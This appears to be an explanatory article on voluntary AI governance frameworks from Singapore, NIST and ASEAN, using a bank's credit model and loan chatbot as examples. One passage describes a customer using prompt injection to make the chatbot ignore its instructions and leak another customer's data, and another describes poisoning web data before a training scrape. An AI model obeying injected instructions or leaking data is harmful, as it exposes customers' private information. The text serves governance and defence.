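# Voluntary governance frameworks for generative AI and how they extend earlier AI assurance toolkits

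## The earlier frameworks and toolkits, and why generative AI strained them

A governance framework for AI is a document that sets out what an organisation should decide, do and record to manage the risks of the AI it uses. Governments and standards bodies have published many of them, and most are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. Singapore released the first edition of its framework in 2019, then built software that companies could use to test their own systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released its framework after that, in 2023.

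All of this work focused mainly on AI that predicts, scores or classifies from past data. Singapore's documents now call this "traditional AI". Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other media in response to a prompt, reached a mass audience only at the end of 2022. Anyone writing a framework after that had to work out how much of the earlier material still applied.

### The basic terms, on a bank's credit-scoring model

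Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict whether a new applicant will default. The AI Verify Foundation, the non-profit that looks after Singapore's testing software, uses a mock model of this kind in its tutorial. If the bank adopts a governance framework, it has to decide who may approve the model, whether a loan officer looks at refusals, and what to tell applicants about how it reached its decision.

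Assurance means gathering and presenting evidence that the system meets stated expectations. Some of that evidence comes from process checks, which are checklist items on whether a practice is in place and what document proves it. For example, the bank might produce a dated memo explaining why it chose this model over a more complex one.

Other evidence comes from technical tests, which measure how the system behaves. Suppose the bank runs the old applications of 100 men and 100 women, all of whom repaid their loans, through the model. The model wrongly predicts default for 10 of the men and 20 of the women. Its false positive rate is 10% for men and 20% for women, so creditworthy women would be wrongly refused twice as often. To decide whether that gap is acceptable, the bank needs a threshold, the score a system must reach to pass. Under the voluntary schemes described here, the bank has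 to set that threshold itself.

An assurance toolkit packages checklists and test software together. Both are useful because a model with complete documentation can still discriminate, and a bank can use a model that does well on a fairness test without making anyone responsible for it.

### Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019 and released a second edition a year later. The PDPC is legally the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) under another name, so both names appear on the documents. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), rests on two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", with people's well-being and safety as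 primary considerations. The framework gives practical guidance in four areas.

Internal governance means giving named people responsibility for the model, training them, and making sure that managers hear about problems. The more distinctive guidance is on human involvement. An organisation places each use of AI on a matrix of the probability and severity of harm, and chooses a degree of oversight to match. With a human "in the loop", nothing happens until a person approves it; with a human "over the loop", a person monitors and can take control; "out of the loop" means no human override at all. An online shop recommending food can leave people out of the loop, since a bad recommendation does the customer little harm. Grab, a ride-hailing company that was making over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, also left people out. A wrong refusal by the bank does more damage, which is an argument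 for keeping a loan officer involved.

Operations management covers the data and the model. The bank should know where its data came from, look for groups missing from the data, and use separate data for training and testing. The PDPC regarded some measures as close to essential, including explainability and robustness (whether the model handles faulty or unexpected input). It suggested more demanding ones, such as having an outside team reproduce the results, only for selected features. The last area, communication with stakeholders, includes telling people that AI is in use and giving them a way to have a decision reviewed. The PDPC gives this example of a useful explanation for a loan refusal: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

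The 2020 text touches on generative AI. The minister's foreword mentions GPT-2, an early text generator, and one passage covers users who manipulate chatbots into giving unacceptable replies. But the text's definition of AI gives predictions, recommendations and classifications as examples of output, and the finished model in the PDPC's diagram of a typical project produces probability scores, as the bank's credit model does.

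The guidance also lets organisations adopt whichever elements they find relevant, and it presents most of them as things they "can consider", so outsiders could learn little from a claim to follow the framework. A self-assessment guide came out with the second edition, but companies still reported on their own practices in their own words.

### AI Verify

The next step was to build something a company could run. In *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*, PDPC (2021) announced work on a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features for early users to try. IMDA and the PDPC launched the result, AI Verify, as an international pilot on 25 May 2022.

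AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which sets out the principles and checks, and a software toolkit, which runs tests and produces a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis by the US-based think tank about a year after the launch, explains how each principle breaks down into testable criteria. Each criterion has a process to carry out and a metric that serves as evidence. It may also have a threshold, although none did in the pilot. Under explainability, for instance, the bank could run software that ranks the factors behind the model's predictions and file a record of the trade-offs it weighed when choosing the model.

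AI Verify's framework has 11 principles, the number usually cited, but companies could check only eight of them in 2022. Future of Privacy Forum marks the other three (security, data governance, and inclusive growth) as not yet applicable. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's website from the time of the launch, also counts eight. Later releases of the software had 85 checks covering all 11 principles. The numbers below come from AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, and the definitions are shortened from its *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

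| Principle | Meaning | Process checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Those affected receive appropriate information | 8 | No |
| Explainability | One can assess what led to a decision | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | The system performs consistently, and others can obtain the same results | 15 | No |
| Safety | The system does not harm people | 9 | No |
| Security | Data and systems stay protected from unauthorised access or change | 14 | No |
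| Robustness | The system works despite attacks and unexpected input | 7 | Yes |
| Fairness | No unintended discrimination | 10 | Yes |
| Data governance | Good practice on data quality, origin and compliance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system | 8 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | People can step in at the right point | 8 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | AI contributes to prosperity for all | 1 | No |

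For each check the company answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable", and a "Yes" requires documentary evidence. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* is 71 pages long and lists 32 of the 85 checks as "Yes", 29 as "No", and all three technical tests as "successfully run". "Successfully run" means only that the software finished the tests, since AI Verify has no pass or fail. The OECD article states that using AI Verify does not guarantee a system free of risk or bias.

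This description of the technical tests is based on AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, which documents a later version. The fairness test computes error rates for each demographic group, including the false positive rate from the bank example, and compares them. The test offers several rates because a model can look fair on one and unfair on another, and it includes a decision tree to help the user choose.

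One explainability method uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. For each input field, such as income or existing debt, it averages how much the prediction changes when that field is added to the others, over all the orders in which the fields could be added, so the bank learns which fields drive its refusals. The robustness test measures the model's accuracy on both the original data and altered data. An algorithm searches for changes to tabular data that cause prediction errors, while the software alters images by applying corruptions such as blur.

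According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023), the original software could test only three kinds of models: binary classification (will this person default?), multiclass classification (is the risk low, medium or high?) and regression (how much will the bank lose?). The foundation says on the same page that the software "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs" (large language models, the kind behind chatbots). The data had to be tables or images, and the foundation promised support for only "most" of those datasets.

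According to AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs*, model and dataset files can be at most 4 gigabytes each, and users must convert text categories into numbers before testing. The Foundation recommends 100 test records, which seems a small sample for a fairness test. If 20 of the 100 are women who repaid, one wrong prediction changes their false positive rate by five percentage points.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

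NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. The framework covers organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI in any sector, and comes with no testing software. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and sorts the work of managing risk into four functions.

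Govern covers the whole organisation. The bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems, makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, trains staff, and has procedures for retiring a system safely. Map covers the context of a single system. The bank establishes what the credit model is for, who will use it, whom it could hurt and what its builders assumed. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, the bank tests and tracks the risks it has mapped, which includes measuring the false positive rates for men and women. Under Manage, it acts on the results by deciding which risks to deal with first, reducing or accepting them, and preparing for things going wrong. Govern applies throughout the other three functions. NIST expects most users to start with Map once Govern is in place, then keep cycling through the functions.

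The NIST framework leaves more decisions to its users than Singapore's AI Verify does. It states that "actions do not constitute a checklist", and users may select among the categories according to their resources. It also does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so two banks could both follow it conscientiously and accept quite different gaps in outcomes between men and women. A claim to be "aligned with the NIST framework" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts were followed.

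The two countries' schemes still overlap a good deal. A table called a crosswalk matches items in one framework to items in the other. In the Future of Privacy Forum's annotated copy (2024), AI Verify's check on data quality falls under the first category of Govern.

NIST plans to revise its framework, according to a notice above the *Executive Summary* (2023) on the agency's website. The notice cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

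### The same bank adds a chatbot

Now the bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about loans. The chatbot is an LLM application, a product that combines a large language model with the bank's instructions to the model, its filters, and the documents the chatbot can draw on. The bank rents the model itself from an AI company. The bank would like to reuse the tests it ran on the credit model.

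The first difficulty is that generative output is harder to score. The credit model returns one of two labels, so each prediction has four possible outcomes: a correctly predicted default, a correctly predicted repayment, or one of two kinds of error. The AI Verify Foundation derives most of its fairness metrics from counts of these outcomes. A chatbot returns free text, so when a customer writes that the bank has refused her and asks what to do next, a person or another program has to grade the reply before it can be counted, and the grader will also make mistakes.

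Some of the chatbot's answers are easy to mark right or wrong, such as the bank's fee for early repayment. Advice to an applicant who was refused a loan is harder to mark, because good advice could take many forms and a fluent, accurate reply may still do harm through what it leaves out. AI Verify's fairness test compares predictions with the ground truth, the known correct answer for each record. Old loans supply a ground truth because the bank knows who repaid, but old conversations don't supply one for advice.

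A chatbot's answers also vary between runs because it usually picks its words partly at random, whereas a typical scoring model gives the same applicant the same score every time. If a chatbot quotes the wrong fee in one conversation out of twenty, asking once will miss the error 95% of the time. The bank would have to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

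The variation also complicates comparisons. The PDPC had recommended changing an applicant's gender or race and checking that the decision stays the same. A chatbot's wording may change even when the tester changes nothing, so the tester has to separate the effect of gender or race from random variation.

AI Verify is also hard to use on a model rented from an AI company. Its tests are "black-box", meaning they look only at inputs and outputs, but AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that the software begins by loading the model as a file, which the AI company is unlikely to hand over. The Foundation later added a way to connect to a model over a network, but only for tabular data. Explainability tests are also a poor fit because they assign influence to fixed fields such as income, which a typed question does not have.

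The paperwork suffers too, because the bank can check the quality of training data only if it can find out what the data were. The PDPC had advised organisations to get such information from their suppliers. NIST warned that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that a deployer may not realise its own use brings risks the developer never considered. Even an excellent report from the developer would cover only part of the product. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's account of a later testing pilot, points out that connecting a model to other data and systems creates more places where things can fail.

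Finally, people will use the chatbot for things the bank didn't list. The credit model takes a form with set fields, but customers can type anything into the chatbot, such as a question about tax, an account of a divorce, or a request for help with a scam email. NIST's Map function includes anticipating uses beyond the intended ones, which is still sound advice, but a bank can't list every possible use of a chatbot. Singapore's harm matrix is also hard to apply, because estimating the probability and severity of harm is much harder for conversations the bank hasn't imagined than for a wrong loan refusal.

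How badly the old tests fit depends on the use as much as on the model. If the bank used a language model only to sort complaints into five categories, the output would again be a label and error rates would work as before, although the 2022 software still could not have tested the model. Rules about who answers for a system, or how a customer gets a decision reviewed, hardly depend on the technology. Some of the risks also predate generative AI. In *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI*, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) distinguishes known risks that generative AI reinforced, such as bias and misuse, from new ones such as copyright infringement and hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact.

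### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

The Singapore dates are those given by the PDPC, the AI Verify Foundation and Morgan Lewis; the American ones are NIST's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2019 | The PDPC releases the first edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework |
| 21 January 2020 | The second edition appears |
| 14 July 2021 | The PDPC announces work on a testing framework |
| 25 May 2022 | IMDA and the PDPC launch AI Verify as a pilot |
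| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework |
| 7 June 2023 | AI Verify becomes open source |
| 30 May 2024 | IMDA launches a separate framework for generative AI |
| July 2024 | NIST publishes a generative AI profile of its framework |
| February 2025 | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation start a pilot in which outside firms test generative AI applications |
| 29 May 2025 | A revised AI Verify testing framework extends the checks to generative AI |
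| 23 July 2025 | The White House AI Action Plan tells NIST to revise its framework |
| 2026 | NIST's revision is still in progress |

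## What Singapore's generative AI framework keeps and adds

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published the final version of Singapore's second framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, on 30 May 2024. It is voluntary, like the 2020 framework, but its scope is much wider. It has nine parts, called dimensions. A company like the bank, with a chatbot built on someone else's model, can act on some of them, but others are mainly for AI developers, cloud companies, governments or researchers.

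### From six dimensions to nine

The structure goes back to *Generative AI*, a discussion paper that the AI Verify Foundation published with IMDA and the company Aicadium in June 2023. The paper covers six risks: mistakes and hallucinations, leaks of private or confidential data, large-scale disinformation and cyber-attacks, copyright disputes, bias, and the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match what people want.

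It described the principles behind the 2020 framework as still applicable but gave two reasons for adding to them. First, companies would increasingly build products on general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. Second, the models could produce realistic content in bulk, and their growing abilities raised doubts about whether people could keep them under control.

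The paper proposed six dimensions. The January 2024 draft framework, Government of Singapore's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), had nine. It moved the labelling of AI-made content out of accountability into its own dimension and added headings for security and incident reporting. The final version kept all nine dimensions and much of the draft's wording.

### Where the 2020 guidance went

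According to a footnote in the final version, the third dimension, trusted development and deployment, incorporates and expands the 2020 guidance. But it takes up only three pages, and most of the material is new. It covers training a model on human feedback to make its answers safer, filtering user inputs and model outputs, and having a chatbot consult trusted documents before it replies (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The three pages don't repeat the matrix for choosing a degree of human oversight or the advice on letting customers have a decision reviewed, so the bank still needs the 2020 document.

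Several of the other dimensions cover subjects that the PDPC deliberately left out in 2020. It set aside legal liability, intellectual property, and the effects of AI on jobs and on unequal access to technology because it considered them big enough for separate study. It also excluded catastrophic failure caused by a cyber-attack. The 2024 framework places these subjects under accountability, data, AI for public good, and security.

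| Dimension | Already in the 2020 framework | New in 2024 | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Named people responsible inside the company; information from suppliers | Dividing responsibility between companies; indemnity, insurance and no-fault cover | Developers first, with cloud providers and deployers; lawmakers |
| Data | Origin, quality and bias of data | Personal data and copyright in training data; shared reference datasets | Developers; policymakers |
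| Trusted development and deployment | Explainability, robustness, human oversight, telling people about AI | Safety training and filters; standard disclosures; a baseline of safety tests | Developers and deployers; industry bodies and sector regulators |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring, reports to management, customer feedback | Channels for outside researchers; reports to authorities | Developers and deployers; governments, to define a severe incident |
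| Testing and assurance | Audits and outside reproduction of results, for selected features | Independent testing to common standards; accredited testers | Testing firms, standards bodies, governments |
| Security | Tests with hostile input; rules for users | Protection against attacks on the model itself | Developers and deployers; makers of security tools |
| Content provenance | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Watermarks and secure records of where content came from | Developers, publishers, platforms, policymakers |
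| Safety and alignment research | No equivalent | Research on making models behave as people intend, and on checking that they do | AI companies, research institutes, governments |
| AI for public good | A general principle of human well-being | Access, public services, retraining, energy use | Governments, with companies and schools |

### Accountability

In 2020 the PDPC focused mainly on who answers for an AI system inside one company. A chatbot usually involves at least three companies: the developer of the model, the cloud provider that hosts the application, and the deployer. (The 2024 framework uses "deployer" for both the firm that builds an application and the firm that offers it to users, which may be different businesses.) When the chatbot gives a bad answer, it can be hard to tell which company's work caused it. The discussion paper had pointed out that the model and the software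 around it interact in ways that are hard to separate.

IMDA and the Foundation suggest dividing responsibility in advance, according to how much control each company has. They take the idea from cloud computing, where the provider sets out which safeguards it supplies for the basic infrastructure and which ones customers must supply for the applications they run on it. By 2024 some cloud providers, including Microsoft, had extended parts of these arrangements to AI, starting with security.

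How much control the bank has depends on the kind of model it uses. With a closed model, it sends questions and gets answers, but can't inspect or change how the model produces them. With an open-weights model, the bank can download the model and run it itself, but it doesn't get the training data or code. A fully open-source model comes with everything needed to retrain it from scratch. With more control, the bank would also take on more responsibility, including a duty to download the model from a reputable platform to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with it.

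The framework doesn't set out the actual division of responsibility. It proposes that model developers lead in drawing it up because they know their models best. That is a sensible reason, but the arrangement also lets developers write the first draft of their own obligations. According to a footnote, the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

No division of responsibility made in advance will cover everything, so the framework also discusses what should happen after someone suffers a loss. One option is indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun to take on certain risks, such as third-party copyright claims over the use of their products. This protects the bank if a photographer sues over an image in its advertising, but it does not compensate a bank customer who acted on bad advice.

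Insurance could cover more kinds of loss, and the law could make it easier for people to prove that an AI product harmed them. The framework cites two EU directives, still awaiting adoption in 2024, as examples of legal reform. For cases that nothing else covers, it raises no-fault insurance as a possible option. This insurance pays regardless of who is to blame, and the US uses it for some motor accident claims. The injured person doesn't have to find out which company failed, but the company at fault has less reason to be careful unless its insurer charges it more. The framework recommends only further study.

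### Who answers when a chatbot leaks customer data

On 20 July 2026, Singapore's PDPC issued more specific guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI. They set out three roles, according to the law firm summary *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026): model providers, system providers (which build or sell applications) and system deployers. Deployers are primarily responsible for making sure that the systems they choose meet their obligations under the Personal Data Protection Act. The PDPC's guidelines for traditional AI already had the same rule, according to National Law Review. The new guidelines are also advisory, but they interpret legally binding duties (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

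Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot about her loan, and the reply contains another customer's name, income and debts. The bank built the chatbot on a rented model and runs it on a cloud company's servers. The leak could have happened in several ways.

The most likely explanation is probably that the bank let the chatbot search all its customer records and relied on a written instruction to mention only the right ones. The bank chose the data source and could have limited each search to the logged-in customer's records. Neither of the other companies could have done that, so the bank is responsible.

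Alternatively, the developer might have kept the bank's old conversations and used them to train its next model. Models sometimes memorise and repeat pieces of their training data, and the discussion paper cites research finding that they memorise nouns and numbers faster than other parts of a sentence. In this case the developer had control, and under the 2026 guidelines, a model provider that collects personal data from other companies' systems for its own training has to meet all the data protection duties itself. The bank would still have to explain why it chose a supplier that trained on its customers' conversations, and say whether it had asked about this.

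A fault in the cloud company's storage could also have mixed up two customers' files. The cloud company is responsible for securing that layer, and this is the case the cloud industry's arrangements handle best. The three roles in the guidelines don't quite fit a company that only rents out servers, so its duties would presumably come from its contract with the bank and the general rules for firms that handle data for others.

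Responsibility is hardest to assign after a deliberate attack. Suppose the customer had used prompt injection, typing a message designed to make the chatbot ignore its instructions. The developer could have trained the model to resist such messages better, and the bank could have filtered them or given the chatbot access to less data. Both had some control, so the principle of allocating responsibility by control doesn't determine how to split the blame. Under the guidelines, the bank would be the first to answer for its choice of system. How much it could recover from the developer would depend largely on their contract.

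The leaked reply might look identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, the bank needs a log of the customer's input, the records the chatbot retrieved and the model's output. It also needs to know what protections its suppliers had. The PDPC encourages model and system providers to share that information.

### Data

The 2020 advice on data was about quality. IMDA and the Foundation repeat some of it, advising developers to label training data consistently and remove inappropriate content. They also warn of a threat from collecting data off the internet. Someone who knows when a developer will copy Wikipedia can insert false statements just beforehand, and the developer will have the false version even if Wikipedia's moderators soon correct the page.

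The larger addition concerns whether developers may use the data at all. For personal data, the framework mainly advises governments to explain how their existing laws apply. It also recommends more work on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as anonymisation, which allow the use of data while keeping it confidential.

Singapore's discussion paper noted in 2023 that companies could collect public information online without consent if this was reasonable, but that nobody had established whether collecting it in bulk for AI training was reasonable. The PDPC's guidelines of early 2024 covered only systems that make recommendations or decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data* (2024). The 2026 guidelines answered the question by allowing developers to collect personal data without consent from pages that are open to anyone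 without restriction, as Rahmat Lim & Partners explain. If the data is behind a paywall or login, the developer must first assess whether it still counts as publicly available, based on the barrier's purpose, how hard it is to get past, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. In arguable cases, the developer must keep a written record of its reasoning and produce it if the PDPC asks.

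The rules for a company's own customer data are stricter. If the bank wants to train a model on its customers' conversations and no exception applies, it needs their consent. A general notice that data may be used for "new product development" is not enough, according to Baker McKenzie. The bank has to explain what data it will use, how and why, and how customers can refuse or withdraw consent. Customers can also ask to see or correct their data after training. These requests are fairly easy to meet when the data is in a database that the chatbot searches, but much harder when the model was trained on it. In the second case, the PDPC suggests filtering the model's output for now, removing wrong data before the next round of training, and adopting better technical methods as they mature.

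Copyright is less settled, and the framework reports the arguments without choosing between them. Copyright owners want payment, fear competition from models trained on their work, and ask for licences and a right to opt out of legal exceptions for data mining. Others reply that training doesn't infringe copyright because it doesn't use the creative expression in a work, and that getting permission from every owner is impractical. The framework calls for dialogue between the parties, which gives developers little guidance on what to include in their training data.

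The framework's last proposal on data is that governments and others build shared datasets. Reference datasets would help developers train and test models, much as laboratories evaluate drugs against reference standards. Datasets in languages with little online text would help models serve speakers of those languages.

### Security, safety research and the public good

For security, the framework starts from security-by-design, the established practice of reducing weaknesses at every stage of building and running a system. Generative AI makes this harder because users can type anything. Firewalls and similar tools mostly restrict how machines exchange data and block patterns defined in advance, so they work poorly on long, free-form conversations. The framework proposes input filters that recognise unsafe prompts and reflect the risks of a particular field, and forensic tools that could find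 malicious code hidden inside a model. It also points to a public database of known attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. The bank could use the filters and the database now, but the forensic tools were still something to explore when the framework came out.

The research dimension starts by acknowledging that existing safety methods don't cover all the risks. It separates research on training models to behave as people intend from research on checking them afterwards. Training research includes replacing some human feedback with feedback from another AI that follows rules set by people. Research on checking includes testing for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself without help, and studying a model's internal workings to find the source of bad behaviour. AI companies did most of this research in 2024, so the framework supports the new public institutes in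 Britain, the US, Japan and Singapore and calls for them to cooperate. Singapore's centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million. A bank can't do this kind of research, but it can ask a developer for the results.

AI for public good covers four subjects: access to the technology, public services, jobs and the environment. The proposals include teaching people to use chatbots safely and recognise deepfakes, helping small firms try AI, sharing data between government agencies, retraining workers, and measuring the carbon emissions from training and running models. The bank could train its staff and choose an efficient data centre, but the framework sets no minimum for either.

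### What a company can be held to

A good argument for such a broad framework is that one written only for deployers, as Singapore's largely was in 2020, would leave some problems with companies that can't solve them. The bank could follow every piece of advice for deployers and still offer a chatbot whose model has memorised strangers' personal details or picked up biases the bank didn't create. The bank also can't set up a system for accrediting testers or make rival companies' watermarks readable by the same software.

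The drawback is that the framework is hard to use as a standard of conduct. Unlike AI Verify, it has no checklist. Many of its sentences recommend that policymakers "consider" something or that the industry agree on it. No single company can comply with those recommendations, so a reviewer can't mark it down for failing to. If the bank announced that it followed all nine dimensions, a reviewer could usefully ask which measures it had taken under each and what documents prove it. The bank might have no meaningful answer for the dimensions on research and public good.

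IMDA and the Foundation seem to have understood this, since they called the framework a "first step" and promised implementation guidelines. A fair judgement of it therefore depends partly on what came later. The 2026 guidelines on personal data are the clearest case of a broad proposal becoming duties that someone can check. In the same month, Singapore published transparency guidelines for chatbots and a guide to federated learning, a way of training a model on several organisations' data without pooling it, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI*. For testing, it has produced a Starter Kit for LLM applications, run a pilot with outside testers and revised AI Verify. But the personal data guidelines don't settle who must compensate a customer harmed by a chatbot's bad advice if no personal data was leaked.

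### The ASEAN guides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Singapore belongs, uses two guides meant to be used together. The first, ASEAN (2024), was written for traditional AI and recommended setting up a regional working group and adapting the guide to generative AI. The second, an expanded edition, followed on 17 January 2025 (IMDA, *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*).

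The expanded edition, ASEAN (2025), has the same nine dimensions as Singapore's framework, with the same names. Its six main risks are also close to those in Singapore's discussion paper, except that it lists AI systems pursuing the wrong goals separately, among risks for future consideration. The main difference is that ASEAN wrote the expanded edition for policymakers. It recommends action at the regional level and makes no recommendations for national governments. Under accountability, for example, it suggests forums where developers, deployers, cloud providers, regulators and civil society could agree on what shared responsibility means, perhaps leading to a voluntary framework. Under data, it proposes a list of sources in the region's languages, to support models such as PhoGPT, which the company VinAI trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese.

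This avoids some of the confusion in Singapore's version, because a company can see that most of the recommendations are for someone else. For its own practices, it has to consult the 2024 guide, which ASEAN says still applies unless the expanded edition specifies otherwise.

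## What the US generative AI profile adds to the general framework

In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI supplement to its general framework of 2023, as President Biden had instructed in his executive order on AI. The supplement is titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024). In NIST's usage, a profile applies the general framework to one setting, application or technology.

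NIST's generative AI profile puts all of its suggestions under headings from the 2023 framework, whereas Singapore gave generative AI nine headings of its own. If the bank has organised its credit model records by the NIST framework, it can file its chatbot records in the same order.

### How the profile attaches to the framework

NIST divides each of the framework's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into categories, and each category into subcategories, which briefly describe things the organisation should have in place. Govern 1.7, for instance, covers procedures for retiring AI systems safely. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to do this, and the profile adds further suggestions for generative AI.

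NIST describes the framework and the Playbook as "already applicable" to generative AI and encourages organisations to keep using them. The bank therefore needs the same general procedure to retire its chatbot as it does to retire the credit model. It should also consider the profile's additions, which include data leaking after the shutdown, other systems that depend on the chatbot, and users' emotional entanglement with it. The last point matters more for a companionship app than for a loan chatbot.

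The general framework has 72 subcategories, and the profile adds suggestions to 49 of them. The other 23 include those on training staff (Govern 2.2), making executives responsible for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3) and deciding whether a system should go ahead at all (Manage 1.1). All three matter for a chatbot, and a bank that worked from the profile alone would miss them. NIST left subcategories out because its working group had concentrated on other subjects, and it said it might add them later.

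### Reading an action number

NIST calls each suggestion an action and gives it a number, such as GV-1.1-001. "GV" stands for the Govern function; the other functions are abbreviated MP, MS and MG. "1.1" is the subcategory on understanding, managing and documenting legal requirements. "001" is the first action under that subcategory, which is to align the development and use of generative AI with the law, including privacy and copyright law.

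Each action has one or more risk tags. GV-1.1-001 is tagged "Data Privacy", "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" and "Intellectual Property". The tags come from a list of 12 risks that NIST considers new with generative AI or worse because of it. Below the actions for each subcategory, NIST also lists the kinds of work involved, such as "Governance and Oversight" or "AI Deployment". The bank can use these to decide which department should handle an action.

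The tags are only a rough guide. Suppose the bank worries most about its chatbot inventing fees or loan terms, which NIST calls confabulation. If the bank filtered the actions by the "Confabulation" tag, it would find 18 but miss two of the ones it needs most: MP-2.3-001, on comparing the system's output with known facts, and MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking. NIST tagged both only with "Information Integrity".

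The profile also has some errors in its action numbers and risk tags. One action is numbered "GV4.3--001", with the hyphens in the wrong places, and GV-1.4-002 is tagged with civil rights violations, which is not one of the 12 risks. These errors wouldn't bother a reader, but an automated import could drop or misfile those rows.

### How many actions there are

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, puts the number of actions at over 400. Other summaries give just over 200, and a count of the rows in the final document gives 212.

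| Function | Subcategories in the general framework | Subcategories with added actions | Added actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 212 |

The higher figure may come from NIST's public draft of April 2024, which had the same title as the final version. Readers who find "over 400" in a company's policy can check which version the company used.

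The number of rows is a poor measure of the work involved, because some rows are large and others overlap. MS-2.11-004, for example, lists eight things to examine for bias in training and test data. At least four rows call for adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail (MP-2.3-005, MP-5.1-005, MS-2.7-007 and MS-4.2-001), so a single well-planned testing programme could cover them all.

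Many rows also don't apply to the bank. It rents its model, so it can't remove duplicates from the training data (MS-2.10-003) or measure how much of that data another AI produced (MS-2.11-005). NIST acknowledges that actions for developers may not be relevant to deployers, and leaves each organisation to work out which apply.

### From a subcategory to a record

Govern 1.6 is a good example because it results in a document that a reviewer can ask to see. Under the general framework, the organisation has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and resources those mechanisms according to its risk priorities. The bank might already have a spreadsheet row for the credit model, with its name, owner, purpose and latest test date.

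The profile has three actions on inventories. Under GV-1.6-001, the bank adds its generative systems to the inventory and adjusts what the inventory has to contain. Generative AI now comes built into ordinary software such as word processors, and listing every instance may not be worth the effort, so in GV-1.6-002 NIST suggests writing down which embedded systems the inventory can leave out. The bank should choose these exemptions carefully, because if it exempts the writing assistant in its email program, it may never ask whether staff paste customers' details into it.

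GV-1.6-003 suggests what a generative system's entry could contain beyond the usual information. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

| What NIST suggests considering | The bank's entry for its chatbot |
|---|---|
| The underlying model, its version and how the company accesses it | Rented model, March version, accessed through the developer's online service |
| Where data came from, including versions | Loan guide of 2 February; fee table of 1 March |
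| Known issues, from the company's own bug reports or public incident databases | Sometimes quotes last year's early repayment fee; fix due 15 April |
| Who oversees the system, and what they have to do | Head of customer service reviews 50 conversations a week; duty manager can switch the chatbot off |
| Special rights, and personal or sensitive data | Chatbot can see names and loan balances; contract bars the developer from training on conversations |

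The model version is probably the most useful of these, because an AI company can replace the model behind a service without changing the bank's website. If the entry shows a new version from June but the latest test report is from March, a reviewer can see that nobody has tested the system customers are now using. The reviewer could also compare the inventory with the bank's invoices from AI companies to look for unlisted systems.

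NIST doesn't prescribe the entry's format or how often to update it. GV-1.6-003 lists items to "consider", so a bank could leave some out and still follow the action, especially if it recorded why.

Other actions use methods the company already has. Under Measure 2.11, on fairness, NIST suggests applying ordinary fairness metrics wherever generative AI is part of a process that produces a category or a number, which would include a language model that sorts complaints. For free text, NIST suggests in the same action (MS-2.11-002) running field tests with different groups of people, red teaming with prompts that change a detail such as gender, and having people label a sample of real outputs.

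### The four subjects the working group covered

The profile came from a public working group that NIST limited to four subjects: governance, pre-deployment testing, content provenance and incident disclosure. Most of the profile's actions concern one of these, and an appendix explains the reasoning behind them.

NIST mostly recommends that companies extend their existing governance practices. The appendix lists 25 existing tools and practices that also work for generative AI, including audits, change control and whistleblower protection. A company can keep its current risk levels or revise them, though NIST thinks generative systems may need more human review, record-keeping and management oversight.

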